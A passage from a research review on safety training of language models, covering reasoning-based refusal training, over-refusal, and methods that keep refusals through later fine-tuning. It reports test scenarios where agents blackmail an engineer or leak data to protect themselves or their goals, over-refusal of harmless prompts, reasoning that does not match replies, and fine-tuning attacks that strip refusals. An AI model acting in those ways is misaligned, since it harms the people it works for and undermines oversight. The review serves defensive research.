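When the training prompts were all harmful, the reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless prompts as well. A one-line refusal earned the maximum reward on every harmful prompt, so the model could get it without reasoning. Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful, on which a model can score well only by helping. The reasoning became longer again, and the harmful-looking requests in particular reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

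They also trained comparison models on the same prompts. On average over four attacks, reinforcement learning without reasoning balanced safety and over-refusal better than fine-tuning on reasoning did, and the combination was best. Fine-tuning tended to overfit to the kinds of prompt in the training set, and changing the proportion of harmful prompts made little difference to it. So at least in this small model, the training objective mattered more than the presence of reasons.

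*SAVeR²* scores the reasoning itself as well as the reply. Its reward for harmful prompts adds up four grades from GPT-4o, with equal weights:

R = R_assessment + R_harmlessness + R_consistency + R_usefulness

The grades cover whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and reply are both free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the reply offers safe advice. For each prompt, another model first writes notes on what to look for. Removing the harmlessness grade hurt the 7B model most, lowering its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 66.4%.

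The method also changes the training step. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for mathematics, code and other general tasks. If their inner product is negative, the safety step would make the model worse at those tasks, so training replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the conflicting part. The 7B model's average on general tests barely moved, from 65.5 to 64.8. The guarantee covers only small steps and the tasks in the training mix.

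Even when trained on reasoning, the model needed harmless examples to limit over-refusal. Adding them cut its average refusal rate from 47.7% to 22.3% on three tests of harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests, while its average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. One of the tests comes from FalseReject, the same source as the harmless training prompts, but over-refusal also fell by 18 to 32 points on the other two.

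### Reasons for an agent's conduct

Two studies from Anthropic's alignment blog give some of the clearest comparisons between training on demonstrations and training on reasons. Both test agents for misconduct rather than refusals, using fictional jobs in which a model could protect itself or its goal by, for example, blackmailing an engineer or leaking company data.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated dilemmas much like the test and kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. To get better explanations, they generated the answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, then removed it before training, as in context distillation. They turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning, so "reasons" here means the explanation it gives openly. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved.

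| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it matched the result of training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader alignment assessment. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so dilemmas very different from the test are not enough without high-quality answers.

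Kutasov and colleagues also found a benefit from diversity alone. They took harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning and, without changing the requests, added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misconduct then fell somewhat faster during training. This context is easy to overlook when varying topics and phrasings, but a model that has only seen refusals in plain chat may treat the lack of tools as part of the pattern for when to refuse.

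The other study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different synthetic documents, and then on the same conversations about cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the documents determined which one each copy generalized from. A refusal dataset that fits both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that contain alarming words" has the same ambiguity, although nobody has shown that documents explaining the refusals would resolve it.

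Training on these documents and then fine-tuning lowered the rate of agent misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A baseline modelled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment lowered it to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, the baseline did as well in Qwen3-32B, so the documents' advantage may be largest when there are few demonstrations.

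Li and colleagues also compared a document that only stated five rules with two longer ones of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into detailed subrules. Both longer documents reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This suggests that the reasons in a refusal dataset should explain the policy, not just cite it.

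### Unfaithful reasons, cost and surviving shortcuts

A written reason is useful only if it influences the reply. The model that scored its own reasoning 0.0 and then complied shows that it doesn't always do so, and a model can also give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. On a test of reasoning safety in *SAVeR²*, a 7B model trained with one reward for overall safety gave safe final answers 98.8% of the time, but its reasoning passed only 27.3% of the time, barely more than before training (24.6%). The pass rate for reasoning was 46.0% with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and the same reward, and 77.9% with separate grading of the reasoning.

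However, grading the reasoning rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader, which could make it a less reliable record of why the model decided as it did. Li and colleagues mention avoiding this problem as a possible advantage of their documents, which improved behavior without any training on private reasoning.

An attacker can also try to make the model skip its reasoning. Kim and colleagues optimised prompts to make the model start a harmful answer where its reasoning should be. Only 68.7% of the TARS model's outputs then contained the marker that ends the reasoning. The model was safe in 92.8% of those cases and in 83.8% of the rest, so its safety didn't depend entirely on finishing its reasoning. But Kim and colleagues note that a stronger version of the attack could do more damage.

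Reasons take more compute to generate and to use. AIDSAFE took about 35 seconds per prompt on four large GPUs, or about two days for 5,000 prompts if that figure accounts for batching. Every later answer is also longer, though perhaps not by much. Sreedhar and colleagues found that guard models trained on one-sentence explanations of about 15 tokens matched those trained on 300-token explanations on standard safety tests (both scored 0.841). On policies that were new to the guards, the longer explanations did better, at 0.878 against 0.854. A guard trained half with and half without explanations scored 0.847 on the standard tests without writing any. Some of the benefit may therefore remain after the reasoning is switched off, though this hasn't been tested here on models that refuse.

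Training on reasons can also make a model less capable. Qwen2.5-7B's score on general knowledge fell from 75.8% to 60.5% after AIDSAFE training, and to 55.7% after training on the existing answers instead. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Gemma scored 40–44% after reasoning training and 53–55% after plain fine-tuning.

The most serious objection for a dataset builder is that a model trained on reasons can still learn shortcuts. In their DeShortcut-Align work, Liu and colleagues found a reasoning model that refused harmless versions of harmful requests almost as often as the harmful requests themselves. The *STAR-1* data has the same problem on a smaller scale. It teaches a model to discuss policies, but all 1,000 of its requests are harmful, so the discussion always ends in a refusal. *SAVeR²* reports that a 7B model refused 35.0% of harmless prompts on average after training on this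 data, compared with 4.7% before.

### Whether reasons can replace diversity

Wang and colleagues got a lower attack success rate (ASR) on every unseen kind of request by training on 800 examples with reasons than by training on 5,000 bare refusals. Reasons can evidently substitute for some of the variety in harmful requests, probably because they make the answers more varied. The usual measure of diversity misses this because it only counts variety in the requests. Bare refusals all teach the same response, while reasons connect that response to different features of the requests. This advantage should shrink if the reasons follow a template, since a stock phrase about violating policy could become as uninformative as "I'm sorry".

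Models trained on reasons still need harmless examples. In both reinforcement learning studies, models trained to reason refused far too much until they also practised on harmless prompts, and *STAR-1* suggests the same is true of fine-tuning. Training on reasons also still requires new kinds of request, since persuasion worked 44% of the time. A proper test would compare narrow and broad sets of requests, each answered with and without reasons, while keeping the number of examples fixed. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it varied the dataset's size rather than its breadth.

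Until someone runs that test, a builder who has the budget for either 800 refusals with reasoning or 5,000 without it should probably choose the 800. Part of the budget should go to similar but harmless requests, answered with reasoning of the same length and style. In the filing cabinet example, both answers could start by asking who owns the documents and whether the user may open the drawer. The harmful request would then get a refusal, and the harmless one would get instructions for replacing a lost key.

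## Keeping refusals when the model is fine-tuned again

People who build products on a language model often fine-tune it again for tasks such as summarising messages or writing database queries. This later training can weaken refusals even if its data contains nothing harmful. How much it weakens them depends on the training settings and whether the new data includes any refusals.

### Why the opening goes first

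Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the loss and gradient at each token. Both were much larger at the first few tokens than later, because an aligned model gives a harmful opening a very low probability but predicts the rest of the answer fairly well once it has begun. The first training steps therefore mostly change the opening of the answer, which a shallow refusal depends on. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

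Harmless data also produced large gradients at the first tokens of the answer. Llama-2 tends to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in a summarisation or database dataset start directly with the summary or the query. The model assigns those first tokens low probability, so training changes its predictions there sharply, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this also disrupts the openings of refusals. Most of the increase in ASR came in the first ten steps, which fits their explanation. On Samsum, a set of chat messages with summaries, ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and reached 25.5% at the end of the full run of more than 600 steps. On the database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

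*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including a tendency for fine-tuned models to revert towards what they learned from their much larger pretraining data.

### More refusals beforehand

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more refusal training makes a model less likely to become unsafe when it is fine-tuned again. They gave two chat models either 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned every weight in each model on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

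| Extra safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR before | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR after | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR before | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0.0% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 67.5% |

Before the Alpaca training, the extra examples made both models look perfectly safe. Afterwards, the models with 256 extra examples were less safe than those with none, and adding 10,000 helped only Llama. The larger set paired harmful prompts with explicit refusals by GPT-4o, so it added more refusals of one kind and doesn't test whether more varied refusals would help.

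Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples weakened refusals even when the examples weren't unusual. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, and the Llama models still ended with an attack success rate (ASR) between 52.7% and 70.6%. Earlier work had attributed the loss of refusals to a few outliers whose gradients conflict with safety.

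These figures come from harsh training, however. Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples, which most teams would notice and treat as a failed run. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, Llama's ASR was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA delayed the damage in Llama without preventing it. Qwen's ASR was 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

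Gentler fine-tuning can leave refusals almost intact. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, LoRA training on 5,000 news-classification examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench only from 7.0% to 8.0%. When harmful examples made up 5% of the data, the rate was 93.0%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models for five passes on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose during the first pass or two and then fell, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they had started.

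They also found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those answers unsafe. A team that sees ASR rise after fine-tuning should therefore read some of the answers before concluding that the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

### What is left after the refusals stop

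Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and disrupts only the step from recognizing harm to refusing. They decoded the activations at each layer into tokens and found that the signal for refusing words still rose through the network after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying words now rose earlier and reached a higher level.

They also copied the final layer's activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activation determines the next token almost directly. Copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage was.

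The lost refusals were easy to restore. After the 100-example run, training on just 10 safety examples brought ASR back to 0%, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Starting the answer with a refusing phrase, without any further training, lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model that had seen 10,000 extra refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra examples. The large refusal set had evidently taught the model something about how to continue a refusal, but hadn't protected the beginning of one.

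Guo and colleagues tested the model's general knowledge after the repair but did not test for over-refusal, so the ten examples might have taught the model to refuse almost any request that sounds alarming.

### Holding the first tokens steady

If the damage starts in the opening, a developer can try to limit how far the opening moves. Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary fine-tuning loss with

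−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log rₜ )

where rₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t of the training answer, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives it. The number βₜ sets how strict the constraint is at each position. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so rₜ = 1 and wₜ = 1, and the loss behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. As the model raises a token's probability above its original value, wₜ shrinks and the model learns less from that token. A larger βₜ makes wₜ shrink sooner.

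Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. With these values, a token that has become ten times as probable as it was before fine-tuning has a weight of 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four, and 0.89 after that. The model can learn the content of the new answers almost freely, but the first few tokens of its answers stay close to what they were.

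With this loss, ASR after training on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on Samsum, it was 3.2% compared with 23.4%, and summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, hardly changed (50.1 compared with 51.7). Accuracy on school mathematics fell more, to 37.4% from 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

However, the constrained runs in those comparisons also used warm-up, where the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs did not. An ablation in the same paper separates the effect of the constraint from that of warm-up. In the second row of the table, the training data has the model describe itself as absolutely obedient and open every answer by agreeing.

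| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

When the model was fine-tuned on Samsum, a harmless dataset, warm-up accounted for nearly all of the protection, and the constraint had no effect without it. This makes sense if most of the damage happens in the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect until the model has already changed. On harmful examples, warm-up alone didn't help, but the constraint helped a great deal. A team with harmless data should therefore try warm-up before adding the constraint to its loss.

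Varying the weight β by position also mattered. With β = 0.1 at every position, the attack success rate on the harmful examples was 86.2%. With β = 2 at every position, it was 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell to 2.1% because the model could hardly learn anything.

The constraint has worked less well on newer models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* mixed 500 harmful examples into 4,500 mathematics problems. With the constrained loss, ASR on HarmBench was 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 94.5% and 87.0% with ordinary training. Qwen's accuracy also stayed at 56.0%, about where it began, while ordinary training raised it to 81.7%.

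The alternative proposed there constrains about 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "cannot", wherever they occur in the answer. It lowered ASR to 29.5% for Qwen and 0.0% for Llama, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Hiding the user's request from the aligned model contributed more to this than the choice of tokens. In an ablation on news classification, constraining only those tokens, with more weight on the most important ones, lowered ASR from 73.0% to 51.5%. Also computing the aligned model's predictions with the request hidden lowered it to 10.5%. An aligned model given both a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer may itself be likely to continue the answer, which makes its predictions a poor reference for the new model.

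### Safety data in the style of the new task

The remaining remedies add refusals to the new training data without changing the loss. Xiao and colleagues studied which refusals to add. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for the same style of answer, such as a list or a poem. ASR rose most on harmful requests for that same style. Harmful requests that asked for a list in different words from the training data also had a clearly higher ASR, so the model had linked compliance to the idea of a list, not just to a phrase. This is the reverse of a refusal trigger, because a harmless cue comes to predict a helpful answer.

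Their defence, SafeStyle, rewrites a small number of refusal examples into the style of the new data. For example, a team fine-tuning a model to write poems would add a request for a poem explaining how to break into the filing cabinet, paired with a refusal. For each of six styles, Xiao and colleagues added 50 such examples to 10,000 instructions in that style, then tested the model with harmful requests that asked for the same style. They also tested Dolly and Alpaca, two general datasets with mixed styles, and for these they added common style phrases to the 50 examples. The table shows how ASR changed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points.

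| Fine-tuning data | No safety data | Unmatched safety data | Matched safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |

Averaged over the six styles, unmatched refusals achieved about 69% of the reduction that matched ones did, so most of the benefit in this model came from having any refusals in the data. Matching helped most for the narrow, unusual styles and added less than one point on Dolly.

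The other two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-12B, show the same pattern, with some larger gaps. After training on legal documents, Qwen's ASR rose by 70.5 points with no safety data and 44.5 with unmatched data, but fell by 6.4 with matched data. A competing method that paraphrased the safety examples to resemble the new task raised ASR by 43.6 points, about as much as unmatched data did, so it matters which feature the examples share with the task.

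SafeStyle's matched data also interfered less with the new task than the constrained loss did. On legal documents, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 29.7 points with SafeStyle and by 11.5 points with the constrained loss. Both methods kept the attack success rate close to or below its starting level.

The 10,000 harmless instructions probably help prevent over-refusal. They are in the same style as the refusal examples, so the model can't learn to refuse because of the style, just as contrastive benign examples stop it from refusing because of a particular word. But they rarely cover the same alarming topics, and Xiao and colleagues didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful. A team could also add a few such requests in the new style.

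### When resemblance hurts

Safety data that resembles the later task can have the opposite effect if it comes first. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own chat models from the base version of Llama-2-7B so that they could choose the original safety data. They selected the refusal examples with activations most similar to the later task's, those least similar, or a random set, and then fine-tuned the models on that task.

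With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness score after training on Alpaca was 44.7% for the most similar data and 39.7% for the least similar. Mixing general refusals into the Alpaca data as well, at 3% of its size, lowered the scores to 27.7% and 17.3% and widened the gap from 5 points to about 10.

The effect is less regular with 1,000 safety examples. Randomly chosen data did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar data and 45.3% for the least similar. If similarity were the main cause, the random set should have fallen between the other two. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect. Using all roughly 7,700 examples gave 32.3%, better than any selected subset.

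The two findings are compatible. When a model is trained on refusals first and similar harmless examples later, the later training probably changes the features the refusals depended on, and its data contains nothing to counteract that change. When both are in the same dataset, training steps that favour compliance compete with steps that favour refusing. A developer who doesn't know how customers will fine-tune a model can't choose safety data that differs from all of their data, so it is more practical to include plenty of safety data in the original training and add refusals matched to the task once it is known.

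### Choosing examples by response and category

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, selected safety examples in two other ways, by response type and by variety. For variety, they took equal numbers from each category of harm. They drew from a public set of 2,483 examples labelled safe, which contains refusals of harmful requests, harmless answers to such requests, refusals of harmless requests and ordinary helpful answers. In a first test with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

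In one experiment, researchers added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mix with LoRA. A reward model scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without the safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Even across categories | Even across categories, refusals only |
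|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The paper's summary reports up to 41% less harmfulness with 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches the result of a related method that chose 100 refusals by their similarity to examples of each category, which lowered the harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39. The 41% reduction is therefore relative to a model with no safety data, and the reduction relative to 100 random safety examples was 24.5%. The 0.05% also appears to be ten times too small, since 100 out of 20,000 examples is 0.5%. The result comes from a single selection of examples, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44).

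Most of the improvement came from the number of examples. With 150 examples, random selection lowered the score by 0.89, balancing the categories lowered it by a further 0.16, and keeping only refusals lowered it by another 0.13. With 100 examples, balancing the categories made almost no difference (0.02), and keeping only refusals lowered the score by 0.23. By 500 examples, the choice of examples hardly mattered.

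A carefully selected set of 150 safety examples did about as well as 205 randomly chosen ones would have, judging by the scores of smaller and larger random sets. Writing 55 more refusals takes little effort for most teams. But over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, so a smaller, cleaner set could still be worthwhile if it gave the same protection with fewer unnecessary refusals.

Llama-2-7B here may be the base model, since the paper labels other models "Instruct" but not this one. In that case, the main experiment is more about teaching refusals than keeping them. The selected refusals also beat random examples in Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, which were definitely aligned beforehand, and lowered the score there by 11–16%.

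*SPARD* (2026) chooses safety examples that are relevant to the new task and different from one another. It reports better protection than mixing in randomly chosen safety examples when the new data contains harmful examples. But the method also changes the training updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

If a team has a few dozen refusals to add, the evidence supports first checking that each one refuses a harmful request, then rewriting them in the style of the new data if that style is narrow. Spreading them evenly across categories of harm is also sensible, but it has the weakest support of the three. None of these studies varied the amount, style and category of refusals together.

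### Who can apply each remedy

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) divides protections during fine-tuning into those that add safety data to the new data and those that keep the model's weights close to the aligned version. Both kinds, like warm-up and the constrained loss, need the cooperation of whoever runs the training.

A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can use all of these methods. Because it can see the uploaded data, it can match the style of its refusals to that data. After fine-tuning, it can test the model and repair it with a few more safety examples. The constrained loss is most useful here as protection against customers who upload bad data on purpose. A filter that looks for harmful text could miss such data, since the obedient-identity examples, for instance, needn't contain any harmful request.

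A developer who releases a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it, but can train it beforehand on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, for some protection. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on these examples and then fine-tuned it on Samsum, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the examples. They used neither warm-up nor the constraint in this fine-tuning. The developer can also publish refusals and recommended settings, but can't make anyone use them.

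For released weights, these remedies can reduce accidental loss of refusals, but they can't stop someone from removing refusals deliberately, because that person can leave out the safety data and use the ordinary loss. The recovery-trained model still reached an attack success rate of 55.2% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples.
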